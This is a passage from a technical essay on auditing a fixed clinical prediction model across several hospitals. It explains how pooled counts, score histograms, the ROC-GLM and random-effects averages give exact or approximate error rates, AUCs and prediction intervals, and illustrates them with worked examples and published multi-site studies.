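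None of this depends on the model's complexity. Whether the alert model is a three-line rule or a neural network with billions of weights, each patient contributes a single 0 or 1, and the auditor estimates one proportion rather than hundreds of coefficients. The bias *b* in the formula *b*² + *v*/*K* is zero, so the error keeps falling as sites join. The standard error of the pooled sensitivity is 1.0 percentage point, compared with 3.5 at B and 5.7 at C. Sites also don't need a minimum number of records. A clinic with two cases adds two to the denominator and introduces no bias.

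The hospitals must fix the model and its threshold before they look at the test records. If each hospital tried many thresholds and reported the error rate for the one that did best on its own patients, each rate would be somewhat too low. Pooling the results would not cancel this bias, because it has the same direction at every hospital. Training the model on some of the test records causes the same problem.

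Companies that use the same chatbot could also add up their counts of wrong answers, provided they all define a wrong answer the same way.

### Brier score and calibration

The Brier score is also an average over patients. *Distributed non-disclosive validation of predictive models by a modified ROC-GLM* (Schalk, Rehms and colleagues, 2024) describes how to compute it in DataSHIELD. Each site sends its number of patients and the sum of their squared differences between predicted probability and outcome. If the sums are 810 at A, 400 at B and 150 at C, the pooled Brier score is 1,360/15,000, or 0.091.

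Sudjianto and Liu (2025) point out in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* that the log loss adds up in the same way. Each patient contributes minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. The log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If the model gives a case a risk of 1%, that patient adds 0.98 to the Brier score sum and 4.6 to the log loss sum. A predicted risk of exactly zero for a case would make the total infinite, so the sites need to agree on a minimum probability beforehand.

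To check calibration, the auditor divides the predicted risks into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. Each site sends three numbers per bin: the number of patients, the sum of their predicted risks, and the number of cases. Suppose that in the 20–30% bin, hospital A has 400 patients, predicted risks summing to 100, and 120 cases, while hospital B has 150 patients, a sum of 37, and 48 cases. The model predicted an average risk of 24.9% for these 550 patients, but 30.5% of them had the disease, so it underestimated their risk.

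The result is exact only if every site reports every bin. In the DataSHIELD version, a site releases a bin only if it holds a minimum number of patients, which Schalk and colleagues set at five. If site C has four patients in the 20–30% bin, it sends nothing for that bin. Leaving out those patients would barely change the result here, but such omissions can change it noticeably when all the sites are small.

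Many developers summarise calibration with the expected calibration error, which is the average absolute gap between predicted and observed risk across the bins, weighted by the number of patients in each bin. Hospitals should not compute it separately, because it is biased upwards in small samples.

To measure calibration error across hospitals, the sites have to send their counts of patients and cases in each risk bin, because averaging locally calculated errors gives a biased result. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model predicts a 20% risk for 25 patients at each of 25 hospitals. By chance, some hospitals will have more than five cases and others fewer, so the observed rate at each hospital will typically differ from 20% by about 6 percentage points. Calibration error ignores the direction of these differences, so they don't cancel out, and the average stays at about 6 points even if more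 hospitals are added. If the counts are added up first, the bin contains 625 patients and the expected error is 1.3 points.

Even after pooling, a bin can hold too few patients to give a reliable observed frequency. Wider bins hold more patients but hide the differences between them. Cormode and Markov analysed how well pooled bins can be used to recalibrate a model's scores, and found that the remaining calibration error falls only with the cube root of the number of records, so halving the error takes eight times as many records.

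### Which patients the model fails

An auditor cannot tell from an overall sensitivity of 84.8% which patients make up the 15.2% of positive cases that the model missed. The hospitals can split their counts by one or two characteristics, such as sex.

| Hospital | Cases, women | Missed | Cases, men | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 40 (10%) | 600 | 60 (10%) |
| B | 160 | 64 (40%) | 40 | 16 (40%) |
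| C | 25 | 5 (20%) | 25 | 5 (20%) |
| Total | 585 | 109 (18.6%) | 665 | 81 (12.2%) |

In the pooled totals, the model misses a larger share of women than men, but at each hospital it misses the same share of both. The gap arises because hospital B, where the model does badly, contributes a much larger share of the women than of the men. A regression of the misses on both sex and hospital separates the two effects and gives sex a coefficient of zero.

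If that regression is an ordinary linear regression, the auditor can run it exactly in one round, and each coefficient is a difference in the miss rate, in percentage points. Logistic regression is preferable when misses are very rare or very common in some groups, because it keeps the predicted probabilities between 0 and 1. However, it needs DataSHIELD's repeated rounds to match the pooled fit.

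Splitting the counts becomes impractical as the number of characteristics grows. Two sexes, five age bands and three levels of kidney function make 30 groups, which leaves fewer than seven cases per group on average at B. A regression works better because it estimates one effect for each characteristic instead of a separate rate for each combination, but it assumes that the effects add together.

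With hundreds of characteristics, the auditor needs the lasso, and debiasing becomes necessary again. For 500 variables, five of which matter, the debiased average would need roughly 470 cases per site, and only hospital A has that many.

A regression on false alarms uses the records of non-cases, of which A has 9,000, B has 3,800 and C has 950. The three hospitals could therefore probably use a one-shot debiased regression to find out which patients trigger false alarms, but not which cases the model misses. To study the misses, the auditor could choose about ten characteristics in advance and fit an ordinary regression without a penalty, which requires no debiasing.

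### Why the AUC does not add

The AUC is an average over pairs of one case and one non-case. When the two patients are at different hospitals, neither hospital can compare their scores.

Suppose a model gives every case at site 1 a score of 0.4 and every non-case 0.2. At site 2 it gives every case 0.9 and every non-case 0.6. Within each site all cases score higher than all non-cases, so both sites report a perfect AUC of 1. If the sites have equal numbers of cases and non-cases, the four kinds of pair are equally common:

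| Case | Non-case | Does the case score higher? |
|---|---|---|
| Site 1 (0.4) | Site 1 (0.2) | Yes |
| Site 2 (0.9) | Site 2 (0.6) | Yes |
| Site 2 (0.9) | Site 1 (0.2) | Yes |
| Site 1 (0.4) | Site 2 (0.6) | No |

The pooled AUC is therefore 0.75. No weighted average of the two reported values can equal this, because both are 1.

Sudjianto and Liu give the general formula,

$$\text{AUC}=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}w_{ij}\,\text{AUC}_{ij},$$

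where AUC<sub>*ij*</sub> is the chance that a case from site *i* scores higher than a non-case from site *j*. The weight *w<sub>ij</sub>* is the share of all case and non-case pairs that come from those two sites. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (2019) had already split the AUC in a similar way to compare demographic groups, and named the terms for pairs from different groups the xAUC.

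The pooled AUC can also be higher than a local one. In a small example by Sudjianto and Liu, one group has an AUC of 1 and the other 0.5, but the pooled value is 0.89 because the model ranks every pair from different groups correctly. An auditor who saw only the pooled value would not notice that the model does no better than chance in the second group.

Pairs from different sites make up 43% of all pairs in the three-hospital example. With 25 hospitals of equal size and equal shares of cases, they would make up 96%, so the local AUCs would contain almost none of the information that determines the pooled AUC.

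Each local AUC is an unbiased estimate of that hospital's own AUC, which measures how well the model ranks the hospital's patients. This ranking matters if staff use the scores to decide whom to examine first. The pooled AUC instead measures how well the model ranks patients from all the hospitals on one list, which matters if those patients compete for the same beds in a regional unit.

The pooled value can also help reveal problems with using a common threshold. In the two-site example, a threshold of 0.3 works perfectly at site 1 but raises an alert for every patient at site 2. A threshold of 0.7 works perfectly at site 2 but misses every case at site 1. Any common threshold misclassifies at least a quarter of the patients, while separate thresholds would misclassify none. A low AUC between sites can mean that one site's patients receive higher scores whatever their outcome, perhaps because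 its laboratory uses different equipment.

van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, argue that the value within centres is the relevant one for decisions made inside a hospital. They examined a model that predicts death after traumatic brain injury, using 2,081 patients at 35 European centres. Their measure, the c-index, extends the AUC to data on the time until an event. The overall c-index was 0.80, but half of the centres had values outside the range from 0.70 to 0.81.

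The average of the centres' c-indexes ranged from 0.75, when all centres were weighted equally, to 0.84, when each was weighted by the precision of its estimate. Precision weighting is risky here because a small centre can have a very high c-index by chance and, with it, a misleadingly small standard error. One such centre raised the precision-weighted average. An auditor who asks for an average of local AUCs should therefore fix the weights in advance, because choosing them afterwards could change the result by almost 0.1.

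### Score histograms

The auditor cannot get the pooled AUC by adding up the hospitals' AUCs, but can compute it from their counts. At any fixed threshold, sensitivity and specificity are proportions, so adding up the hospitals' counts gives their exact pooled values. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate (1 minus the specificity) as the threshold moves, and the AUC is the area under this curve. If the hospitals send their counts for enough thresholds, the auditor can draw the pooled curve and calculate the area under it.

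Each site divides the range of scores into the same bins and reports the number of cases and non-cases in each. With 100 cases and 100 non-cases at each site, the two-site example gives the following histogram.

| Score | Cases (site 1 + site 2) | Non-cases (site 1 + site 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0 + 0 | 100 + 0 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 100 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 100 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0 + 100 | 0 + 0 |

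Cormode and Markov estimate the AUC from the added counts. If bin *i* contains *p<sub>i</sub>* of the *P* cases and *m<sub>i</sub>* of the *M* non-cases, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{AUC}}=\frac{1}{PM}\sum_i p_i\Big(\sum_{k<i}m_k+\tfrac12 m_i\Big).$$

A case scores higher than all the non-cases in lower bins. The order within a bin is unknown, so the formula counts half of the pairs of a case and a non-case in the same bin as correct. In the table, the 100 cases in the second bin score higher than 100 non-cases, and the 100 cases in the top bin score higher than 200. That makes 30,000 correct pairs out of 40,000, so the estimate is 0.75, which is the true value.

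The only error comes from pairs in the same bin. Even if the formula is wrong about all of them, the estimate is off by at most

$$\frac{1}{2PM}\sum_i p_i m_i.$$

The auditor can compute this limit from the totals, which gives a guaranteed range for the pooled AUC. With only two bins, 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1, each bin in the example would hold 100 cases and 100 non-cases. The estimate would be 0.5 with a possible error of 0.25 in either direction, and the true value of 0.75 is at the upper end of that range.

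If *L* bins each contain the same number of patients, the error is at most 1/(2*L*), so 50 bins guarantee an error of at most 0.01. Cormode and Markov prove that the error falls faster, in proportion to 1/*L*², when the numbers of cases and non-cases change smoothly with the score. About 100 bins then give an error near 0.0001. In their tests on three public data sets of 600,000 to a million records each, the errors stayed below 0.001 with modest numbers of bins.

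No site knows at the start how the pooled scores are distributed, so the sites can't yet choose bins with equal numbers of patients. They can instead count patients in very narrow bins of equal width, and the central computer can merge neighbouring bins until they hold about equal numbers of patients. A risk score with only a few possible values, such as a points system from 0 to 10, needs just one bin per value. The result is then exact if tied pairs count as half, as is usual.

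*Federated Computation of ROC and PR Curves* (Xu and Cormode, 2025) extends the approach to the whole curve. The central computer adds up the histograms and finds the quantiles for cases and non-cases, meaning the scores below which 1%, 2% and so on of each group fall. It then joins the quantiles with a smooth rising curve and reads off the sensitivity and false positive rate at any threshold. An auditor can therefore choose a threshold after the hospitals have sent their histograms, which restores some of the flexibility lost in a one-shot design.

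The error in an estimated curve can be measured by the area between it and the true curve. This is a stricter test than comparing AUCs, because a curve that is too high in one place and too low in another can still have the right AUC. With *Q* exact quantiles for each group, the area between the curves is at most 1/(*Q* − 1), or 0.01 for 101 quantiles. In experiments with about 100 estimated quantiles, it was often close to 0.001.

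The theory for estimated quantiles assumes that no narrow range of scores contains a large share of patients. Real scores often break this assumption. In one test data set, 40% of non-cases scored below 0.01, but the method remained accurate.

Adding the sites' histograms gives the same result however the patients are distributed among the sites, so the method works equally well when one hospital has only severe cases or much higher scores than the others. This is a major advantage over averaging the hospitals' ROC curves, which would produce a perfect curve in the two-site example.

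Precision is harder to estimate than the ROC curve when cases are rare, because a small error in the false positive rate means many extra false alarms for each case. Xu and Cormode prove their better error bound for a precision curve only if there are at least 0.1 cases per non-case. The three hospitals together have 0.09, and B alone has 0.05. When cases are this rare, an auditor who wants the whole precision curve should ask for narrower bins.

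Narrow bins require little data transfer. A version with about 1,000 quantiles needs roughly 32 kilobytes per histogram and a single round of communication. But narrow bins can reveal information about individual patients. Hospital C has 50 cases, so 50 bins would hold one case each on average, and a rule requiring at least five patients per count would block most of them. Using ten bins would raise the error bound to 0.05. Secure aggregation allows narrow bins by showing the central computer only the sum over all hospitals, but it can take up to four rounds of communication.

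### The ROC-GLM in DataSHIELD

DataSHIELD users have another option in the dsBinVal package. It uses the ROC-GLM, which describes the ROC curve with a regression. (GLM stands for generalized linear model, the family that includes logistic regression.) The simplest version assumes that the sensitivity at a false positive rate *t* is

$$\text{ROC}(t)=\Phi\big(\gamma_1+\gamma_2\,\Phi^{-1}(t)\big),$$

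where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The whole curve then depends on two numbers, and the AUC is Φ(γ<sub>1</sub>/√(1 + γ<sub>2</sub>²)). This is exactly right if the scores of cases and non-cases each follow a normal distribution. For other distributions it is an approximation.

Schalk and colleagues fit the curve across sites as follows:

1. Each site adds random noise to the score of every non-case and sends the noised scores to the central computer.
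2. The central computer pools them into a survivor function, which gives the share of all non-cases that score above any chosen value, and returns it to the sites.
3. Each site looks up every one of its cases in this function. The result, called a placement value, is the share of non-cases from all sites that score higher than that case.
4. For each case and each false positive rate *t* on a grid, the site records a 1 if the placement value is below *t* and a 0 if not. The share of 1s at *t* is the sensitivity at that false positive rate.
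5. The sites jointly fit a probit regression to these 0s and 1s. Probit regression resembles logistic regression but uses Φ, and DataSHIELD fits it by the same repeated exchange of score vectors and information matrices.

The shared survivor function makes comparisons between sites possible. In the two-site example, half of all non-cases score 0.2 and half score 0.6. Without noise, a case at site 1 with a score of 0.4 has a placement value of 0.5, and a case at site 2 has a placement value of 0. The average is 0.25, so the pooled AUC is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

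The sites have to share more information to calculate the confidence interval. Its width depends on how much the placement values vary among the cases and how much the corresponding values vary among the non-cases. Calculating the values for the non-cases requires a survivor function for the cases, so the sites also have to send noised scores for the cases. For each variance, the sites first calculate the overall mean together, then add up the squared deviations from it.

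This method requires several rounds of communication: the sites send their scores, get the survivor function back, and then go through several more rounds for the regression and the variances. The sites also send a noised value for each patient, which is not a summary statistic, so privacy depends entirely on the noise.

#### How much noise the method can tolerate

The amount of noise depends on ε, δ and the model's ℓ<sub>2</sub>-sensitivity, which is the largest change in its score between two neighbouring inputs. This is unrelated to diagnostic sensitivity, the share of cases that the model flags. A model with higher ℓ<sub>2</sub>-sensitivity needs more noise to hide any one patient.

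Schalk and colleagues simulated 10,000 data sets with between 100 and 2,500 records and true AUCs between 0.5 and 1, and split each at random among five sites. They wanted the estimated AUC to be within 0.01 of the ordinary AUC from the pooled records. Without noise, the average difference met this target except for AUCs between 0.95 and 0.975, where it was 0.011.

However, the ROC-GLM tended to slightly underestimate AUCs below about 0.8 and slightly overestimate those above. This bias comes from the assumed shape of the curve, so adding more sites would not remove it. The area between the fitted and actual curves averaged 0.032, which is larger than the errors in the AUC because parts of the fitted curve that were too high and too low cancelled out in the AUC.

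With noise, the accuracy depended heavily on the settings. In a preprint of the same title, Schalk, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) advised caution for models with an ℓ<sub>2</sub>-sensitivity above 0.07, based on simulations in which δ was between 0.1 and 0.5. These settings offer little protection, because δ is roughly the chance that the privacy guarantee fails. The published paper tested much smaller values of δ and gives no single cut-off. For an ℓ<sub>2</sub>-sensitivity of 0.1 and an ε of 0.5, the AUC was reliable only if δ was as high as 0.1. For an ℓ<sub>2</sub>-sensitivity of 0.3, the AUC was reliable only if ε was 10, which allows one patient's record to make a result about 22,000 times as likely.

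The random splitting in the simulations is also favourable to the method, because the five sites differ only by chance. The simulations therefore do not test the method on hospitals with different patients.

#### The breast cancer test

Schalk and colleagues then applied the method to a public data set of 686 patients with breast cancer. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on 412 of them to predict who would survive two years without a recurrence. Of the remaining 274 patients, they left out 24 whose follow-up ended too early and divided the other 250 among five artificial sites with 45 to 55 patients each. The model's ℓ<sub>2</sub>-sensitivity was 0.178, and they chose an ε of 5 and a δ of 0.01.

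| Measure | Distributed | Pooled records |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.697 | 0.679 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.615–0.769 | 0.598–0.751 |
| Brier score | 0.184 | 0.184 |

The Brier score was the same in both analyses, as it should be for a measure that can be calculated by adding site totals. The AUC differed by 0.018, almost twice the target. This difference is small compared with the width of the confidence interval, but it changed the conclusion about whether the AUC was above 0.6. The interval excludes 0.6 in the distributed analysis but not in the pooled analysis, so only the distributed analysis would have passed the model.

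The privacy protection was weak as well. With an ε of 5, one patient's record can make a result about 150 times as likely. The paper recommends keeping δ below 1 divided by the number of records, or 0.004 for 250 patients, but the test used 0.01. Stronger protection would have required more noise and probably made the AUC less accurate.

The distributed calibration curve had missing bins. All five sites had enough patients to report the three lowest of the ten bins, but at least one site had too few in each of the others. The pooled curve suggested that the model might overestimate the chance of survival without recurrence, but the distributed curve did not show this.

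The preprint had reported a much smaller AUC error, 0.004, for the same data. It used an ℓ<sub>2</sub>-sensitivity of 0.016, less than a tenth of the later figure, and a δ of 0.4. Schalk and colleagues now call the result of their example overly liberal. They recommend using the method with caution, preferably on large data sets, and not as a black box.

For an audit of a few hospitals, score histograms look like the better choice. They need fewer rounds of communication, they contain no individual scores, and their error bound does not depend on the shape of the curve. The summed counts also show how the placement values vary among cases and non-cases, so they can be used to calculate an approximate confidence interval without further communication.

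The ROC-GLM is better than histograms for comparing groups of patients, because its regression can include characteristics such as age and sex. One fit can then produce a separate ROC curve for each group. With histograms, the hospitals would have to count every group separately, leaving even fewer patients in each bin. The package also works within DataSHIELD's existing disclosure checks. Schalk and colleagues developed it partly to validate a multiple sclerosis model at five hospitals.

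## What an overall error rate means when hospitals differ

Adding up the hospitals' counts gives the same error rate as pooling the records, but that rate describes one particular mix of patients. The alert model caught 90% of the cases at hospital A and 60% at hospital B, with the same weights and threshold. The gap is more than eight times its standard error, so chance cannot explain it. Real differences like this, which statisticians call heterogeneity, contradict the first of the four premises, that every site is estimating the same quantity.

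A fixed model has no single error rate because its errors also depend on the patients. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2016) identifies case mix as a major reason, meaning the patients' characteristics, their treatments and how common the disease is. Case mix can change a model's performance even if every characteristic has the same effect on risk everywhere. The Wells score, a checklist for diagnosing blood clots in deep veins, was developed in hospital outpatients, where 3% of the patients it rated as low-risk had a clot. In general practice, where doctors selected and defined suspected cases differently, 12% of low-risk patients did. Hospitals can also differ in how they measure a biomarker, how they treat patients and how early they detect disease.

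Some measures depend directly on how common the outcome is. If a share π of patients are cases, then

$$\text{error rate}=\pi\,(1-\text{sensitivity})+(1-\pi)\,(1-\text{specificity}).$$

Tertulino, Alencar and Almeida (2026), in *Protocol Choices Matter More Than the Aggregation Algorithm*, studied 49 US hospitals where between 5.3% and 17.5% of intensive care patients died in hospital. Suppose a model flags 80% of the patients who will die and 5% of those who will survive, at every hospital. Then 47% of its alerts would be correct at the hospital with the lowest mortality, and 77% would be correct at the hospital with the highest. Its overall error rate would be 5.8% at the first hospital and 7.6% at the second.

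The AUC depends on the patients too. Riley and colleagues describe a study of a model for coronary heart disease in which the AUC rose by about 0.05 for every five-year increase in the standard deviation of patients' ages. A model that relies on age is less able to tell higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones at a hospital where everyone is about 70.

### Four averages of three sensitivities

Any overall sensitivity is a weighted average of the hospitals' sensitivities, which are 90%, 60% and 80%. Four common ways of weighting them give results between 77% and 88%.

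| Weighting | Weights of A, B and C | Average | Standard error (points) | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By number of cases | 80%, 16%, 4% | 84.8% | 1.0 | Share of all cases at these hospitals that the model catches |
| Equal | 33.3% each | 76.7% | 2.2 | Average sensitivity of these three hospitals |
| Inverse variance | 90.7%, 6.8%, 2.5% | 87.7% | 0.9 | One sensitivity common to all hospitals, if it exists |
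| Random effects | 34.7%, 33.6%, 31.7% | 76.8% | 10.7 | Average sensitivity in a wider group of hospitals |

Weighting by cases is right for a regulator who wants to know how many patients the model has missed at these hospitals, which is 190 out of 1,250. But the result depends on how many cases each hospital contributes. If A had contributed only 200 cases and the model had still caught 90% of them, the overall sensitivity would be 75.6%, even though the model and the mix of patients within each hospital were the same.

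Equal weighting suits an auditor who treats each hospital as one unit, for example when each hospital must decide for itself whether to keep using the model. The overall error rate is then less precise than if hospitals were weighted by their number of cases.

### Why inverse-variance weights favour extreme rates

Inverse-variance weighting is a standard choice in meta-analysis because it gives the smallest standard error. If the hospitals have weights *a<sub>j</sub>* that add up to 1, and their estimates have variances *v<sub>j</sub>*, the variance of the average is the sum of *a<sub>j</sub>*²*v<sub>j</sub>*. This sum is smallest when each weight is proportional to 1/*v<sub>j</sub>*. For a sensitivity *p<sub>j</sub>* based on *n<sub>j</sub>* cases, the variance is *p<sub>j</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>j</sub>*)/*n<sub>j</sub>*, so

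$$a_j\;\propto\;\frac{n_j}{p_j(1-p_j)}.$$

The product in the denominator is largest when the error rate is 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as the rate approaches 0 or 1. It is 0.09 at hospital A and 0.24 at hospital B, so each case at A gets 2.7 times the weight of a case at B. The weighted average is therefore lower than the model's error rate across the pooled patients, because the model does better at A, where the estimate is less variable.

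If all the hospitals had the same true sensitivity, inverse-variance weights would be proportional to their numbers of cases. In practice, each hospital's variance has to be calculated from its own observed rate, which biases the pooled estimate even when the true rates are equal. Suppose the true sensitivity is 90% at two hospitals with 50 cases each, and by chance the model catches 48 cases at one and 42 at the other. Pooling the counts gives 90 of 100, which matches the true sensitivity. Inverse-variance weighting gives 93.3%, because the hospital with 48 detections gets 78% of the weight.

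Adding more hospitals does not remove this bias, because hospitals where the model did well by chance always get more weight. A hospital where the model caught all 50 cases would have an estimated variance of zero, so it would get all the weight. The small centre in the brain injury study by van Klaveren and colleagues raised the precision-weighted c-index in a similar way. When hospitals can send counts, an auditor has little reason to use inverse-variance weights for a proportion.

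### The random-effects average

A random-effects model treats the hospitals as a sample from a wider group whose true sensitivities vary. Hospital *j* has a true sensitivity θ<sub>*j*</sub>, drawn from a distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and its observed sensitivity differs from θ<sub>*j*</sub> by chance. The auditor has to estimate both μ and τ.

A common method begins with the inverse-variance average p̄ and measures how far the hospitals are from it:

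$$Q=\sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{(p_j-\bar p)^2}{v_j}.$$

If all *K* hospitals had the same true rate, *Q* would be about *K* − 1 on average, or 2 for three hospitals. Here it is 71.7. With *w<sub>j</sub>* = 1/*v<sub>j</sub>*, the method converts the excess into an estimate of the variance between hospitals:

$$\hat\tau^2=\frac{Q-(K-1)}{\sum_j w_j-\sum_j w_j^2/\sum_j w_j}.$$

This gives τ² = 0.033, so the standard deviation between hospitals is about 0.18, or 18 percentage points.

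The random-effects average then weights each hospital by 1/(*v<sub>j</sub>* + τ²). Even C's sampling variance, 0.0032, is small compared with the τ² of 0.033, so the three weights are almost equal. The result is 76.8%, almost the same as with equal weighting. The standard error is 10.7 points instead of 2.2 because it covers not only the chance errors in measuring these three hospitals but also the possibility that three other hospitals might have had quite different sensitivities.

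Three hospitals are too few to estimate τ precisely. Another common method, which adjusts τ² until *Q* calculated with the new weights equals 2, estimates τ at 0.15 instead of 0.18. A 95% confidence interval for τ runs from about 0.07 to 0.96. Values above 0.5 are impossible because error rates lie between 0 and 1, and the standard deviation of numbers in that range cannot exceed 0.5.

The statistical model also assumes that the hospitals resemble a random sample of the wider group. Hospitals that volunteer for an audit may have better records or more experienced staff than those that refuse, and weighting the volunteers' results cannot show how the AI model performs at the others.

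Many studies report heterogeneity as *I*², the share of the variation between estimates that is due to real differences. In the example it is (71.7 − 2)/71.7, or 97%. Riley and colleagues warn that *I*² can mislead when the studies are large. If each hospital had ten times as many cases and its sensitivity stayed the same, *I*² would rise to 99.7%, although the differences between hospitals would not have changed.

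### What to expect at a fourth hospital

A hospital considering the alert model can use a prediction interval to see what the model's sensitivity might be at its own site. A confidence interval for μ does not give this range, because μ is an average over hospitals.

The new hospital's sensitivity differs from the estimated average for two reasons. The hospital differs from the true average, with variance τ², and the estimate of the average is itself uncertain, with variance SE². These errors are independent, so their variances add up, and the approximate 95% interval is

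$$\hat\mu\;\pm\;t_{K-2}\sqrt{\hat\tau^2+\text{SE}^2}.$$

The multiplier comes from a *t* distribution, which is wider than the normal distribution to allow for the uncertainty in τ. Riley and colleagues use *K* − 2 degrees of freedom. The multiplier is close to 2 with hundreds of sites, but it is 12.7 with three sites, which leave only one degree of freedom. The square root is 0.21, so the interval is 0.77 ± 2.67, or −1.9 to 3.4, which contains every possible sensitivity. Some statisticians use *K* − 1 degrees of freedom, but the resulting interval, −0.14 to 1.67, also contains every possible sensitivity.

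Analysts usually avoid impossible values by computing the average and the interval on the logit scale, where a proportion *p* becomes ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and then converting them back to proportions. This keeps the interval in the example between 0 and 1, but it still covers almost that entire range.

Switching to the logit scale also changes the averages. A logit has a variance of about 1/(*np*(1 − *p*)), so inverse-variance weighting now favours rates near 0.5 rather than near 0 or 1. The inverse-variance average falls from 87.7% to 82.7%. The random-effects average rises from 77% to 79%, but once converted back to a percentage it describes the median hospital. The mean over hospitals in the same model is about 75%. An auditor should therefore choose both the scale and the weights before seeing the results.

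More hospitals would make the prediction interval useful, but only up to a point. The table below shows the interval on the logit scale, assuming further hospitals had the same average and spread as the first three.

| Hospitals | 95% prediction interval for a new hospital's sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0% to 100% |
| 5 | 6% to over 99% |
| 10 | 19% to 98% |
| 25 | 25% to 98% |
| No limit | 28% to 97% |

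With 25 hospitals, the 95% confidence interval for the median hospital would be about 70% to 86%, and it would keep narrowing as more hospitals joined. The prediction interval would barely change, because the real differences between hospitals would remain.

Riley and colleagues give an example in which the two intervals support different conclusions. Debray and colleagues had tested a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis on 10,014 patients in 12 studies. They divided the number of cases the model predicted by the number observed, so a ratio of 1 is ideal. The average ratio was 1.02, with a confidence interval of 0.79 to 1.32, which looks excellent. But the ratios in individual studies ranged from 0.49 to 2.08, and the prediction interval for a new population was 0.38 to 2.72. In a new population, the model could therefore predict anywhere from fewer than half to more than twice the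 actual number of cases. Riley and colleagues judged it inadequate without improvements.

Their own analysis of QRISK2, which predicts the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, gave a more favourable result. Across 364 British general practices, the average AUC was 0.83 (confidence interval 0.826 to 0.833), and the prediction interval for a new practice was 0.76 to 0.88. Earlier validations had combined all the practices and so could not show this range.

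The same method can identify sites worth investigating. A site's observed rate includes its own chance error, so the interval for comparing it with the others must add the variance of that error to the two variances already under the square root. Sites outside this interval are unusual even after allowing for their size. About 18 of 364 practices would fall outside a 95% interval by chance, so a low result justifies investigation but doesn't prove there is a problem.

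### How much models vary between real sites

The largest of these multi-site tests evaluated software that outlines brain tumours on MRI scans. Zenk, Baid and colleagues (2025), in *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, sent 41 trained models to 32 institutions on six continents, 24 of which had contributed no training data. Each institution ran the models on its own scans, though technical problems limited five institutions to a subset of the models. The study compared each model's outline with an expert's using the Dice score, which is twice the volume the two outlines share, divided by the sum of their volumes. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no overlap. Two experts outlining the same tumour score about 0.83 on average.

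The best model had a median score above 0.9 at most institutions. But its scores were clearly lower at several, and it failed badly on individual scans even at institutions that had supplied training data. The leading models performed similarly at any one institution, but each model's scores varied much more between institutions. A hospital choosing among these models would therefore learn more from testing them on its own scans than from the overall ranking. Zenk and colleagues had too little information about the patients and scanners to explain most of the differences between institutions, but they conclude that the models may need adapting to individual institutions before widespread use.

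Mitchell (2026) reports more striking figures in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*, a trade press article about MedPerf, the platform for testing medical models at several sites. In the same brain tumour initiative, a model reportedly reached 95% accuracy at one institution and 63% at another. The article doesn't name the model or the institutions, define accuracy, or give the number of scans. Accuracy may mean a Dice score, the measure Zenk and colleagues used. The two institutions may also be the extremes of a larger group, and chance has more influence on extremes, especially if the test sets are small. The figures show that a large gap occurred, but an auditor could not use them to estimate τ.

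*Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (Burkhart, Solo and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a model moves between health systems. The study used 122,251 intensive care stays from the University of Chicago, Northwestern Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Experts had already converted the records to a common format. The patients differed considerably across the three systems. At the University of Chicago, 55% were African American, compared with 12% at Northwestern and 7% at Beth Israel Deaconess. The models used the first 24 hours of a stay to predict 12 later events, including death and the need for a ventilator.

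| Model | Mean AUC at the system where it was trained | Mean AUC at the other systems | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative event model | 0.810 | 0.785 | 0.025 |
| LightGBM | 0.793 | 0.715 | 0.079 |
| Logistic regression | 0.764 | 0.687 | 0.077 |

LightGBM combines many decision trees. The generative event model is a neural network that learns to predict the next event in a patient's record, much as a language model predicts the next word. It outperformed LightGBM by 0.017 at the developer's own hospital and by 0.070 elsewhere, so a test at the developer's hospital alone would have greatly understated the difference between them.

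A completely fixed model may lose more than 0.025. Burkhart and colleagues describe fitting the last step, a small logistic regression for each event, on each data set's own training records, so the network may have benefited from some local adaptation. Their results are also averages over three health systems, so they can't show how much the loss varies among hospitals in general.

Sepsis alerts are probably the closest real equivalent of the alert model in the example. Tertulino and colleagues cite a study by Rajendran and colleagues of how differences between seven hospitals affect models for sepsis and acute kidney injury. But the hospitals trained those models jointly, and how one finished alert performs at each hospital is a different question.

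A model can still be useful when its performance differs between sites. Riley and colleagues describe a model that predicts deaths among breast cancer patients in eight countries. Its calibration slope, which is 1 when the spread of predicted risks is right and below 1 when the predictions are too extreme, averaged 0.99, but the prediction interval for another country was 0.41 to 1.58. After the researchers re-estimated the baseline death rate for each country, leaving the effects of the patients' characteristics unchanged, the average was 1.00 and the interval was 0.93 to 1.08. Most of the variation had come from differences in baseline risk, which a hospital can correct for if it has enough outcome data of its own. The corrected model gives different predictions, so its error rate has to be measured again.

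### Reweighting results to another population

An auditor who knows why hospitals differ can learn more about a new hospital from its patients than from an average over old hospitals. Suppose the three hospitals also record whether each case was severe.

| Hospital | Severe cases | Flagged | Mild cases | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 855 (95%) | 100 | 45 (45%) |
| B | 60 | 57 (95%) | 140 | 63 (45%) |
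| C | 35 | 33 (94%) | 15 | 7 (47%) |
| Total | 995 | 945 (95%) | 255 | 115 (45%) |

Each hospital's totals are the same as before, but the breakdown by severity now explains why they differ. The model catches 95% of severe cases and 45% of mild ones at every hospital, and B has more mild cases.

The auditor can then estimate the sensitivity for any target population by combining the rates for each group:

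$$\text{sensitivity in the target}=\sum_g q_g\,s_g,$$

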